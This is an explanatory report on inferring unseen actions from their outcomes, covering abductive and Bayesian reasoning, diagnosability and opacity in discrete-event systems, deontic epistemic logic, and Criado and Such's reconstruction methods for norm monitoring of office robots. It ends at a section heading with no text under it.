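# Inferring Unseen Actions from Outcomes That Norms Judge

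## What does it mean to infer an unseen action from an outcome?

To infer an unseen action from an outcome is to reason backwards from a result to the conduct that led to it, without having seen that conduct. Auditors and accident investigators do this professionally, and most people do it in everyday life. Research on the subject is spread across several fields. Computer scientists encounter it in multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs or robots that each act on their own. Psychologists study how ordinary people make these inferences, and philosophers ask when it is reasonable to believe the conclusion.

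The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. Someone walks into a shared kitchen in the morning and finds a plate with breadcrumbs and butter on it, a jar of jam, a pack of sugar and an empty milk carton. She concludes that a housemate got up at night for a snack and was too tired to clear the table. She saw none of this, and there are other possible explanations for the items. A burglar may have stopped to eat, or a housemate may have arranged them to make it look as if somebody had eaten.

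The example is complete once we add a house rule that whoever eats must clear up afterwards. The housemate is the *agent*, the one who acts. The *action* is eating at night and leaving the remains (leaving them is strictly an omission, but omissions count as actions here). The state of the table in the morning is the *outcome*. The house rule is a *norm*, a rule that makes an action or a state obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An action or omission that violates a norm is a *breach*. The person in the doorway is the *observer*.

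She also has an *action model*, an account of which actions are possible in each state and what each one brings about. She knows that people sometimes eat at night, that they use up milk when they do, and that milk does not leave a carton by itself. Without this knowledge, she could conclude nothing from the table. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, formally define an action model for robots in an office building. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The robots' only action is moving. A robot can move only if it is in one office and a corridor joins that office to another, and afterwards it is in the second office and no longer in the first.

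Some actions go unseen because watching is expensive. Criado and Such point out that this is why traffic authorities put speed radars only in a few critical places. Other actions happen out of the observer's reach. For example, the authorities cannot watch a black-market sale, but they can detect the money laundering that follows it. When an observer sees only some of the actions or states that matter, this is called *partial observability*. An observer that checks whether agents comply with norms is a *monitor*, which may be a person, an institution or a piece of software.

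### Two kinds of normative outcome

A norm can bear on a visible result in two ways. This report uses "normative outcome" for both, though it is not an established term in any of the fields concerned.

In the first kind, the result is a state that a norm allows or forbids, such as the dirty table. Åqvist (2008) reports a definition from Alchourrón and Bulygin, two theorists of norms, on which a norm enjoins, permits or prohibits "certain actions or states of affairs". Whether a norm governs an action or a state affects what an observer can conclude from the result. If the house rule is "the table must be clear by morning", an observer who sees the dirty table in the morning knows that the household has not met it. If the rule is "whoever eats must clear up", the observer must first establish that somebody ate. A housemate who staged the mess without eating would break the first rule but not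 the second.

Designers of monitoring systems sometimes use this to rewrite a norm so that it fits what the monitor can observe. But this isn't always possible. Criado and Such note that nobody can change trading law to suit what an online marketplace can observe.

The second kind of normative outcome is a response, such as a fine, a reprimand or praise. Who responds depends on the norm. According to *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), an executive body such as the police enforces legal norms, while community members enforce social norms by criticising, ignoring or excluding offenders. Moral norms need no outside enforcer. The absence of a response is therefore often poor evidence that nobody did anything wrong.

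Someone who missed an event can still learn about it from another person's response. In an example from *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues, Alice tells Bob that the goalkeeper was to blame for her football team's defeat. Bob did not see the match, but he can guess that the goalkeeper failed to save an easy shot. Had Alice blamed the striker, he would have guessed that the striker missed an easy goal. This inference has one more step than the kitchen case because the evidence reaches Bob through Alice's judgement. He needs some idea of how football works and how Alice assigns blame, and he has to trust that she knows what happened.

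### Four questions behind one result

Someone who finds the table might naturally ask, "Who did this?" The question could be about at least four things: whether anyone broke a norm, which action broke it, who acted, and whether that person is to blame. Answering one may leave the others open.

An example from Criado and Such shows how the first two differ. Three robots, r1, r2 and r3, serve six offices, a to f, and a norm forbids any robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. Each robot makes one move at every step. Robot r2 starts in office d, from which it can move only to a or e, and both are occupied. Cameras cover only some of the corridors and miss r2's move. The monitor can still determine that r2 broke the norm, because both moves were forbidden, but it can't determine which one r2 made. This is a *discovered breach*: the monitor can determine that a breach occurred,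 but not which forbidden action the agent performed. When the monitor can also determine the specific action, the breach is an *identified breach*.

For r2, the monitor identifies the actor before the action. In the kitchen, the reverse is more likely, since it is fairly clear that someone ate a snack but not known who did.

Before inferring which action occurred, an observer has to ask whether any agent was involved. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reviewing psychological work on how people read physical traces, separate detecting that an agent was present from reconstructing what happened and from explaining why the agent did it. People tend to take order as a sign that somebody has been at work. This tendency can vanish or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, because the natural cause "explains away" the agent. In the kitchen, plates that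 have been laid out point to a person, but a fridge door with a worn seal may well have swung open with nobody near it, in which case there is no breach to trace.

Blame requires a further judgment. Davis and colleagues describe a family of theories in which it comes at the end of a sequence. In Kelly Shaver's 1985 version, an observer first establishes what causal role the person played, then assigns responsibility by asking, among other things, whether the person acted intentionally and could have foreseen the result. The observer blames the person only if there is no justification or excuse. The housemate who left the table because of a phone call from a hospital did break the rule, but few people would blame her. Whether people actually proceed in this order is open to dispute. On Mark Alicke's rival account, the desire to blame someone can arise early and bias the causal analysis itself.

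Criado and Such explicitly leave responsibility out of what their monitor determines, and r2 shows why that is sensible. An agent with only forbidden options may be the victim of a badly designed norm, or it may have put itself in that position, like a driver who is allowed to overtake but, once alongside the other car, can get past only by speeding.

### Three forms of reasoning

*Deduction* gives the strongest conclusions, because they must be true if the premises are. The most important form here is the elimination of alternatives, as in the example of robot r3.

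From office e, robot r3 could move only to a, d or f, and one step later a camera recorded it leaving a. So r3 had moved from e to a.

No camera covered the corridor from e to a. But a robot cannot be in two offices at once, which rules out d and f, and r1 was in office a when r3 set off, so r3's move is an identified breach. Monitoring algorithms carry out this kind of elimination for many agents together. The conclusion is certain only if the list of possible actions is complete. If the action model left out one corridor, the monitor could apply the elimination correctly and still identify the wrong robot as the violator.

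Most observers of human conduct have no such list. Instead, they use *abduction*, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

There are crumbs and an empty milk carton on the table. A housemate's midnight snack would explain them better than a burglar's meal, so we infer that a housemate had a snack.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who originated the idea of abduction, was concerned with how people come up with explanations. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, finds no mention of a *best* explanation in Peirce's writings on the subject. Modern philosophers mostly use "abduction" for choosing among explanations already proposed. The textbook rule is to infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true. "Best" usually means doing well, on balance, on virtues such as simplicity and fit with what one already accepts,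 though philosophers disagree over how to define these virtues precisely.

A more serious problem is that the rule ranks only the explanations somebody has thought of. If the true one is missing, the top-ranked explanation is only what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". A new fact can also overturn an abductive conclusion while all the earlier facts still hold, which cannot happen with a deductive one. For example, if the observer learns that one housemate left for an early train that morning, a hurried breakfast becomes at least as good an explanation as a snack.

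*Bayes' rule* puts numbers on such a contest. The figures here are invented.

In this house, early breakfasts are four times as common as midnight snacks, but a snack is ten times as likely as a breakfast to leave the table dirty. So if the table is dirty, the odds that someone had a snack rather than a breakfast are 1/4 × 10, or 5 to 2.

The general statement, for two hypotheses A and B about the action and an observed outcome E, is

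posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

where P(A | E) means the probability of A given that E has occurred. The prior odds compare the two actions before the outcome comes into it, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. In the example the prior odds come from *base rates*: the base rate of an action is how common it is before anyone considers the outcome in hand. The *likelihood ratio* states how many times more probable the outcome is under one hypothesis than under the other. Base rates favoured breakfast, the state of the table favoured the snack more strongly, and the snack came out ahead. If nothing else could have happened, odds of 5 to 2 amount to a probability of 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

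According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the rule suits inference from effects to causes because it is often fairly easy to find out how probable an effect is when a given cause is present or absent. Physicians, for example, measure how often a test comes out positive in sick and in healthy patients. Two people may then agree on the likelihoods and disagree only because their prior odds differ. This is perhaps too hopeful for unseen conduct, since nobody keeps statistics on such things as how tidy people are after a midnight snack.

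The odds form also lets an observer compare some explanations without listing them all, which neither elimination nor the textbook rule of abduction allows. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, gives an example with three named suspects and 8 per cent of the probability left for everyone else. The relative odds among the three are correct however that 8 per cent is divided. An observer can therefore compare a snack with a breakfast without having thought of the burglar, but she cannot say how probable the snack is overall until she has allowed for him.

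Elimination is the extreme case of the same rule. If the outcome would have been impossible under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out, however favourable its prior odds. Otherwise, evidence weakens hypotheses by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls it central to the Bayesian approach that evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors".

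### Why the backward direction is harder

In the simplest action models, each action has one definite effect, so an observer who knows the action can predict the outcome. Even in these models, inferring the action from the outcome may give several answers, because different actions can have the same effect. For example, a midnight snack, a rushed breakfast, a burglar's meal and a practical joke can all leave the same dirty table.

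Chance widens the difference between predicting an outcome from an action and inferring the action from the outcome. *Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example from American mortality figures for 2000. Of about 16.6 million people aged 75 or over, 1.36 million (8.2 per cent) died that year, yet this age group accounted for 57 per cent of all deaths. Anyone who took 57 per cent as the chance that a person aged 75 or over would die that year would be wrong by a factor of seven. Similarly, someone who knows about snacks can predict what one does to a table, but to infer a snack from a dirty table, they also need to know everything else that might have dirtied it and how common each of those causes is.

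This difficulty lies in the problem itself, and people do not necessarily reason worse from effect to cause than from cause to effect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports one study with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. The participants neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not when they reasoned from effect to cause. Being asked what caused an outcome seems to prompt people to look for alternative causes.

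An argument by the philosopher Carol Cleland suggests the opposite. SERC's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, an essay on a science-education website at Carleton College, presents her claim that most events leave extensive and varied effects. Later events are therefore usually more than enough to determine what came before, whereas one local event is rarely enough to determine what comes next. *When Glaciers Prophesy* (2018), a conference abstract on the historical sciences, gives the example of a baseball tossed towards a window. The window may not break, but if it does, there will be plenty of traces to show what happened.

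The argument is a good one for an investigator who can collect the traces. It helps less when an observer has only one result, such as a failed inspection or an overheard reprimand, as is often the case with norms. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial when it cannot tell some different histories of a system apart. Such a monitor cannot tell a snack from a breakfast using the record alone. It can fall back on base rates or look for another trace, such as crumbs on the stairs up to one of the bedrooms.

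## When does the visible record settle what was done?

A record settles what was done if nothing else could have produced it. Logicians and computer scientists use this idea to define knowledge. An observer *knows* that something happened if it happened in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one. Situations she cannot tell apart are *indistinguishable* to her.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking computer systems while they run, applies the definition to whole histories. The observer considers every history that fits what she has seen so far. She knows that an event occurred if it occurs in all of them, and that it did not if it occurs in none. If it occurs in only some, the verdict is a question mark.

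By this standard, the observer in the kitchen does not know that a housemate had a midnight snack, because a rushed breakfast would have left the table looking the same. The odds of 5 to 2 make no difference, since even an alternative that happens on one morning in a million prevents knowledge. In the office example, the monitor knows that robot r2 broke the norm but not which move it made. Like elimination, this kind of knowledge is only as reliable as the action model.

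### Detection within a bounded delay

An observer sometimes learns of a hidden event only later. For example, a valve that has stuck shut makes no visible difference until somebody tries to open it. Engineers call a system *diagnosable* if the observer always becomes certain of a hidden event of a given kind within a bounded delay.

The standard definition comes from *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, which Meera Sampath and four colleagues published in 1995. A discrete-event system moves from one state to another through separate events, such as the opening of a valve. Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the system can produce, and let f be the hidden event. Let P(s) be the visible record of a sequence s, which is what remains of s after one deletes the hidden events. Then f is diagnosable if

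there is a number n such that, for every s in L that ends with f, and every continuation t with st in L and |t| ≥ n,

every w in L with P(w) = P(st) contains f.

Here st is the sequence s followed by t, and |t| is the number of events in t. In words, n events after f are enough to rule out every innocent explanation of the record, whatever happened before f and whatever happens after it.

The number n comes first in the definition, so the same limit must hold for every occurrence of f. Bollig describes a system with no such limit. After an error, it may look normal for any finite length of time, but its signal eventually changes for good. Because the observer always finds out, Bollig calls the system diagnosable in an unbounded sense, though it is not diagnosable under the 1995 definition. Yoo and Garcia, in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded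 Diagnosis Delays*, introduce intermediate notions in which every delay is finite but no single limit covers them all. Someone who must report a theft to an insurer within thirty days needs the stricter kind of diagnosability, which has a single limit.

### The clerk and the till

Suppose a clerk runs a small shop alone from Monday to Saturday and may at some point take cash from the till. The owner never sees the till and only receives a note each evening that the shop has closed. If the clerk takes cash on Monday, the owner has six notes by Saturday night, the same six an honest clerk would have sent. However many more notes arrive, the record will still match an honest clerk's, so the theft is not diagnosable.

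The owner now hires an auditor, who counts the till every Saturday after closing and reports either "correct" or "short". Assume that he counts accurately, that only the clerk could have removed money, and that the clerk steals at most once. A theft on Monday is followed by six closings and then the report "short", which never appears without a theft. A theft on Saturday is followed by one closing and then the same report. Seven events after the theft are therefore always enough to reveal it, so it is diagnosable within a week. The report "correct" proves that the clerk has taken nothing so far.

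Finally, suppose the clerk can secretly put the money back. He takes it on Monday and returns it on Friday, and on Saturday the auditor reports "correct". The week's record matches that of an honest week. If he never steals again, all later records match as well, so the theft is undiagnosable once more.

The audit still works if the clerk keeps the money: the auditor reports "short" and the owner knows that the clerk took it. Diagnosability fails because it requires *every* theft to come to light, and a theft followed by a secret return does not. The other extreme is *opacity*, which Bollig describes as the dual of diagnosability. An event is opaque if the observer can never know that it has occurred. Theft is opaque in the shop without audits, diagnosable in the shop with audits, and neither in the shop with secret returns.

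Whether the owner should mind depends on what her norm requires. If it requires the till to be full at every audit, a clerk who returns the money in time has complied, and the audit detects every breach. If it forbids taking money at all, the audit misses some breaches. She could switch to the first norm, which she can monitor, but that would allow the clerk to borrow her money between audits.

An observer can also learn from a missing signal. In another of Bollig's examples, a system gives the same signal at every step except when an error occurs. The error itself is invisible, but an observer who counts the steps notices that a signal is missing. Similarly, if the clerk in the shop without audits sent a note every evening except the evening of a theft, an owner who kept count of the evenings would know about the theft.

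### How to test a system

For a shop with one clerk, the possible histories are easy to compare by hand. For larger systems, Sampath and her colleagues devised the *diagnoser*, an automaton that reads only the visible events. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that changes state whenever it reads an event. Each state of the diagnoser lists candidates for the true state of the system, each labeled N if the hidden event has not occurred and F if it has. When every candidate is labeled F, the hidden event has certainly occurred.

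*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) applies the method to heating and ventilation equipment. In one example, a controller operates a pump with a pressure sensor and a valve with a flow sensor. While the pump is off, neither sensor registers anything, whether or not the valve has stuck shut, so both possibilities remain candidates. The controller then opens the valve and starts the pump. If the valve is sound, the sensors register both pressure and flow. If it has stuck shut, they register pressure without flow, and only candidates with a stuck valve remain. But one failure can hide another. If the pump fails to start, the sensors register neither pressure nor flow, whatever the condition of the valve.

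A list with both labels on it does no harm if later events resolve the doubt. The diagnoser fails if there is an *indeterminate cycle*, a loop of such mixed lists that the system can follow forever both with and without the hidden event. In the shop without audits, the list after the first closing is "honest, N; has stolen, F". Every further closing leads back to the same list, and both an honest clerk and a thief can go on closing the shop indefinitely. Both must be able to do so, because if a thief eventually had to do something that took the diagnoser out of the loop, the owner could detect the theft by waiting.

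The diagnoser can be very large, because it may need a separate state for every possible list of candidates. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) presented a much faster test, now known as the *twin plant* method. It runs two copies of the system side by side, which may differ in their hidden events but must produce the same visible ones. A pair of states is ambiguous if the hidden event has occurred in one copy and not in the other. According to Su, Zanella and Grastien, in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations*, the system is diagnosable exactly when no loop contains ambiguous pairs.

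In the shop without audits, the clerk steals on Monday in one copy and stays honest in the other. Both copies produce a closing every evening and return to the same ambiguous pair, which forms a loop. Once the owner hires an auditor, the loop breaks on Saturday because one copy produces "short" and the other "correct". If the clerk can secretly return the money, both copies can produce "correct", which restores the loop.

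With 20 system states and one kind of hidden event, there are 40 labelled candidates. A diagnoser could need up to about a trillion lists of these candidates, but there are only 1,600 pairs. The test can work with pairs because a single pair of matching histories, one with the event and one without, is enough to refute diagnosability.

Opacity offers no such shortcut, since *every* history that contains the secret must have an innocent counterpart. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) reports that deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, so there is very probably no polynomial-time test. Checking that a thief will never be found out is therefore harder than checking that he always will be.

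The quick test works only under certain conditions. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, corrects a 2011 paper's claim that its version of the test needed no assumptions. Zhang presents a system that can halt or run forever without a visible event. The system satisfies the definition of diagnosability, but the 2011 test classifies it as undiagnosable. The 2011 paper suggested adding an invisible loop wherever a system can halt, but in Zhang's example this change makes the system undiagnosable.

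Part of the trouble is that the definition requires the notes to reveal a theft only after n further events have occurred. If every theft ended with the clerk closing the shop for good that same night, those events would never occur, and theft would count as diagnosable even though the notes never revealed it. In practice the silence would soon alarm the owner, but only a model that includes the passing of days can represent this. For designers who cannot rule out halts and invisible loops, *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a polynomial-time test that works without assuming that these are absent.

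Zhang also rejects the 2011 paper's claim of a fast test for several observers who each see only part of the record. That problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast test is unlikely to exist.

### When the record itself is uncertain

The discussion so far assumes that the observer sees every visible event correctly and in the right order. Su and colleagues (2016) drop this assumption and consider records in which the order of some events is unknown, and records in which the observer may have mistaken one event for another or imagined an event that never happened. Their definition requires that a faulty history eventually produce a record that cannot be mistaken for the record of a normal history.

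Su and colleagues also measure how much uncertainty a system can tolerate and still be diagnosable. In their main example, one of the faulty histories leaves the record h, g, e, c. They show that the system is still diagnosable if the observer loses the order of two neighbouring events, because she can tell that h came before e. If she loses the order of three, the same events could have come from a normal history, and the system is no longer diagnosable. Diagnosability is lost more easily when events look alike. Event b, which occurs in another of the faulty histories, resembles a harmless event d, and an observer who may confuse just these two can miss the fault.

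The audited shop differs in the same way. If the auditor's reports reach the owner out of order, a single "short" still proves that the clerk stole, although the owner may not be able to tell in which week. But if a miscount can make an honest till come out "short", that report no longer proves theft. Diagnosability does not depend on how often miscounts happen. Even one a decade makes the system undiagnosable, so an undiagnosable system may still give the owner strong evidence of theft.

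### What follows if others comply

The owner also relies on the auditor to do his job. If he sometimes signs a report without opening the till, he may report "correct" after a theft he didn't discover, so she no longer knows from the report that the money is there. She can still draw the weaker conclusion that if the auditor did his job, the money is there. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* gives a logic for such conclusions. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission.

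In Lomuscio and Sergot's framework, each agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information about the system available to it. A *global state* combines the local states of all the agents with a state of the environment, such as the messages in transit. An agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into *green* ones, which are allowed, and *red* ones, which are not. A crash can count as red, and so can the state that results when an agent fails to follow its protocol. Other agents cannot directly see the colour of an agent's state.

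This gives two kinds of knowledge for an agent i:

Kᵢ φ is true in a global state g if φ is true in every global state that i cannot distinguish from g.

Kᵢʲ φ is true in g if φ is true in every global state that i cannot distinguish from g *and in which agent j is green*.

Kᵢʲ φ means that i knows φ on the assumption that j functions correctly. In other words, i knows that *if* j is in a green state, then φ. Anything i knows outright, it also knows on this assumption, but the converse fails. More importantly, Kᵢʲ φ can be true when φ is false, because the definition excludes situations in which j is red, and the actual situation may be one of them.

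Agent i can always tell that φ follows from the assumption, since this depends only on its own local state, but it may be unable to tell whether the assumption holds. If its information already shows that j is red, no situations that fit the assumption are left to check, so every statement counts as following from it, including contradictory ones. An owner who has caught the auditor signing blank reports should therefore stop reasoning from the assumption that he is honest.

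Lomuscio and Sergot illustrate the logic with the *bit transmission problem*, a standard example in computer science. A sender must get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction, and must also confirm that the bit has arrived. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver sends nothing until it gets the bit, then keeps sending acknowledgements.

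The sender never observes the bit arrive. But if both programs follow the protocol, the receiver sends an acknowledgement only after the bit has arrived. Once the sender gets an acknowledgement, the receiver has the bit in every situation that the sender cannot distinguish from the actual one, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit's value. The receiver cannot tell whether any acknowledgement got through, so it does not know that the sender knows this.

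Now suppose that the receiver can malfunction and send an acknowledgement before it has received anything. Lomuscio and Sergot mark the resulting states as red. If the channel loses the bit but the receiver sends an acknowledgement that arrives, the sender's local state is the same as after a proper exchange. The sender therefore no longer knows that the receiver has the bit. It does know this *on the assumption that the receiver functions correctly*. The sender's reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false here because the assumption doesn't hold.

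The opposite fault, in which the receiver sometimes gets the bit but fails to acknowledge it, does less damage. An acknowledgement still proves receipt, because nothing else can produce one. Only a missing acknowledgement becomes harder for the sender to interpret. The receiver can also correct the omission later by sending the acknowledgement it owed, which returns it from a red state to a green one.

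Assuming that the receiver complies with the protocol helps the sender, which is trying to learn about the bit, but it is useless to a monitor checking whether the receiver breaks the protocol. A premature acknowledgement is the breach the monitor is looking for, and the assumption rules it out from the start.

One remedy is to add a third agent. Lomuscio and Sergot's *The bit transmission problem revisited* (2002) includes a version with a controller meant to enforce the protocol. As *Deontic Interpreted Systems* describes it, the controller cannot see the receiver's internal state, but it watches the environment and blocks premature acknowledgements. If the controller works, the sender can rely on an acknowledgement even when the receiver is faulty. The sender's conclusion now depends on the controller's compliance instead of the receiver's, which is an improvement if the controller is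 more reliable. But if the controller lets a premature acknowledgement through, the sender is as badly misled as before.

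## How can a monitor deduce a breach it did not see?

A monitor can deduce an unseen breach by working out which actions could have produced the record and checking whether every possibility includes a breach. This can succeed even in a system that is not diagnosable, because the monitor has to explain only the record it has, and that record may be conclusive even if others are not.

### Explanations as plans

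The monitor first needs to know which explanations are possible. McIlraith, in *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving*, defines an *explanatory diagnosis* as a sequence of actions that would account for an observation. It describes what happened to a device, whereas earlier research on diagnosis had mostly focused on identifying the faulty part.

Let T be the action model together with what the observer knows about the initial state S₀. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is an explanatory diagnosis of an observation O if T entails that

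each action is possible when its turn comes, and

O is true in do(aₙ, … do(a₂, do(a₁, S₀)) … ).

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. T entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever T is.

McIlraith's example is a flashlight with three parts that can fail: the battery, the bulb and the connection between them. At the start all three work and the flashlight is on, but later it gives no light. Any one of five actions would explain this. Somebody may have turned the flashlight off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it in water or crushed the bulb.

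To reach this answer, the action model must also include what each action leaves unchanged. Otherwise the observer could not conclude that a flashlight stays on until somebody turns it off. Writing this out for every action is laborious, and researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. McIlraith deals with it by giving one rule for each fact that can change. For example, the flashlight is on after an action if the action turned it on, or if it was already on and the action did not turn it off. If the observer assumes that only one action took place, she can get the possible explanations directly from these rules.

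Finding an explanatory diagnosis has the same form as making a plan. A planner starts from an initial state and searches the possible actions for a sequence that reaches a goal. In diagnosis, the observation takes the place of the goal. A program that plans how to make the flashlight go dark would therefore find the same five actions. Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2010) use this correspondence in *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited* to generate diagnoses with existing planning software, and report promising initial experiments.

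Yu, Wen and Liu point out in *Multi-agent Epistemic Explanatory Diagnosis via Reasoning about Actions* that a planning goal may be unreachable, but what was observed has already happened, so a correctly stated diagnosis problem always has a solution. If no solution exists, the observer has made a mistake about the actions, the initial state or the observation itself.

Usually there are too many explanations. Somebody may have turned the flashlight off, then on and off again any number of times. McIlraith calls an explanation *minimal* if no other explanation uses only some of its actions. This excludes actions that don't help explain the darkness, though they may still have happened. Minimality also doesn't help the observer choose among the five single actions. That takes another observation, and the observer can use the explanations to decide what to check. If somebody turned the flashlight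 off, the switch will be in the "off" position, whereas the other four actions leave it on.

### The missing watch

Yu and colleagues extend explanatory diagnosis to several agents, who may not all see the same actions. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carl share an office that nobody else can enter. Each has a drawer in the same desk. Ann leaves a valuable watch in her drawer, as all three know, and goes out. When she comes back, the watch is gone.

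The monitor must explain both why the watch is not in Ann's drawer and why Ann believed it was. Her belief rules out some explanations. If Bob had taken the watch in front of her, she would not have expected to find it in the drawer. The action model therefore has to include who notices each action. When Bob moves the watch, he and Carl know about it, but Ann thinks nothing has happened.

In the model, Bob and Carl can each move the watch from Ann's drawer to the top of the desk, move it back, or move it from the top of the desk to his own drawer. Bob may have put the watch on the desk and then in his drawer, or he may have taken it out and put it back before Carl took it out and hid it in his own drawer. Yu and colleagues suggest preferring explanations that have fewer actions, involve fewer people or have a lower cost, where the modeller assigns each action a cost. The first explanation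 is better in number of actions and people, since it has two actions by one person instead of four actions by two people.

Ann cannot tell from these preferences whom to suspect. If she can see that the top of the desk is empty, the story in which Carl did everything is as short as the one in which Bob did, and involves as few people. A preference for fewer people would also lead her to set aside the possibility that Bob took the watch out and Carl hid it, although that story involves no more actions.

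If Ann finds the watch in Carl's drawer, she can conclude that Carl put it there, because in this model neither man uses the other's drawer. She still does not know who took it out of her own drawer, because the remaining explanations differ about that, although all of them include Carl putting the watch in his.

A further limit is that no program can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether an explanation exists, because the search may have to cover infinitely many states of belief. Yu and colleagues identify several classes of problem for which a program can decide this. One class includes the missing watch. In this class, the preconditions of every action concern only physical facts, such as where the watch is, and the observation does not involve *common knowledge*, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

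### Reconstructing the robots' moves

Because a monitor that may punish somebody needs more than a preferred explanation, Criado and Such make theirs accept an unseen action only if it belongs to *every* explanation that fits the record. They call this reconstruction.

In the office example, the monitor knows where the three robots start, and cameras film only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The robots make two moves each:

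| Robot | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | a to b (filmed) | b to c (filmed) |
| r2 | d to a (not filmed) | a to e (not filmed) |
| r3 | e to a (not filmed) | a to b (filmed) |

For each moment, the monitor keeps a *partial state*, which lists the facts known to be true and those known to be false. Anything not on the list is unknown. The monitor builds the state between the two moves from the postconditions of the filmed first moves and the preconditions of the filmed second moves. Robot r1 has just arrived in b, so it is in b and no longer in a. Robot r3 is about to leave a, so it must be in a. An ordinary monitor, which checks only the filmed moves against the ban on entering occupied offices, finds neither r2's breach nor r3's.

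*Full reconstruction* searches for every combination of unseen moves, with one move for each unseen robot. The moves must fit the partial states before and after them, the filmed moves and each other. Two combinations pass:

r2 from d to a, and r3 from e to a

r2 from d to e, and r3 from e to a

Since r3's move occurs in both, the monitor adds it to the record as if a camera had filmed it, and identifies r3's breach. The monitor also fills in the partial state, for example by adding that r2 is not in b, c or f, which may help it with later moves.

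Robot r2 could have made either of two different moves, so neither move belongs to every combination. Full reconstruction, as Criado and Such define it, therefore does not report r2, even though both moves would break the norm. Full reconstruction also becomes impractical as the number of robots grows, because ten unseen robots with three possible moves each can produce up to 59,049 combinations.

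Criado and Such's faster method, *approximate reconstruction*, considers each robot separately, so here it starts with only 30 moves. For each unseen robot, it lists the moves that fit the states before and after. If only one move is left, the robot must have made it. The monitor adds that move to its record and checks the remaining robots again, repeating this until it can add no more moves. If a robot still has several possible moves and all of them are forbidden, the monitor reports a discovered breach. In the example, approximate reconstruction identifies r3's breach and discovers r2's.

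The shortcut ignores how the robots' moves fit together, so it may list too many possible moves, but the list always includes the true one. It therefore does not lead to false accusations, though the monitor may fail to rule out some moves that did not happen. Suppose a robot can lift a heavy table only with another robot's help, and no other robot was free to help. Full reconstruction would rule out the lift, but approximate reconstruction would keep it as a possibility.

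Discovering a breach is enough to justify watching an agent more closely or excluding it from the system. Choosing a penalty is harder if the possible breaches differ in seriousness. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the least serious one. Their algorithm has to record a specific move, and in the example it records that r2 moved from d to e. The robot actually went to a, so the monitor correctly detects a breach but records the wrong move.

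### How many breaches reconstruction finds

Criado and Such tested the methods on simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. The program placed corridors and cameras at random, and each robot chose at random among its possible moves. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times. The table gives the percentage of all breaches that each monitor detected.

| Corridors filmed | Ordinary monitor | Approximate reconstruction: identified | Approximate reconstruction: discovered |
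|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

When cameras covered 40 per cent of corridors, reconstruction raised the share of breaches the monitor detected from 31 to 52 per cent. The monitor still missed almost half of the breaches, and it detected none when there were no cameras.

Full reconstruction was too slow for large buildings, so Criado and Such compared it with the faster approximate reconstruction in buildings with up to ten offices and five robots. With 40 per cent of corridors filmed, an ordinary monitor detected 32 per cent of breaches and full reconstruction detected 68 per cent. Approximate reconstruction identified 67 per cent and discovered another 5 per cent. Its total was slightly higher because full reconstruction does not count cases like r2's.

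Reconstruction helps much more when the robots have little choice of route, because the monitor has fewer possible explanations to rule out. In a second experiment, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and placed the cameras at random. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, where robots had almost no choice of route, reconstruction raised detection from 51 to 98 per cent. When corridors joined every pair of offices, an ordinary monitor detected 42 per cent, while the approximation identified 49 per cent and discovered 7 per cent.

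Criado and Such also ran simulations with randomly generated actions and norms, in which some actions required another agent to act at the same time. The approximation lost more accuracy here. In small scenarios with a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, full reconstruction detected 56 per cent of breaches, the approximation 45 per cent and an ordinary monitor 32 per cent. Detection again became harder as the number of possible actions grew. In large scenarios, the approximation detected 93 per cent of breaches with two actions but only 39 per cent with 128.

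In these last simulations, the monitors could always see when an agent did nothing. This made their task somewhat easier, because an agent did nothing only when it had no other action available. Even when the monitors could observe no other actions, the approximation identified 36 per cent of breaches in large scenarios. The agents acted at random in all the experiments, so the results do not show how well reconstruction works against agents that avoid the cameras.

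### What the guarantee depends on

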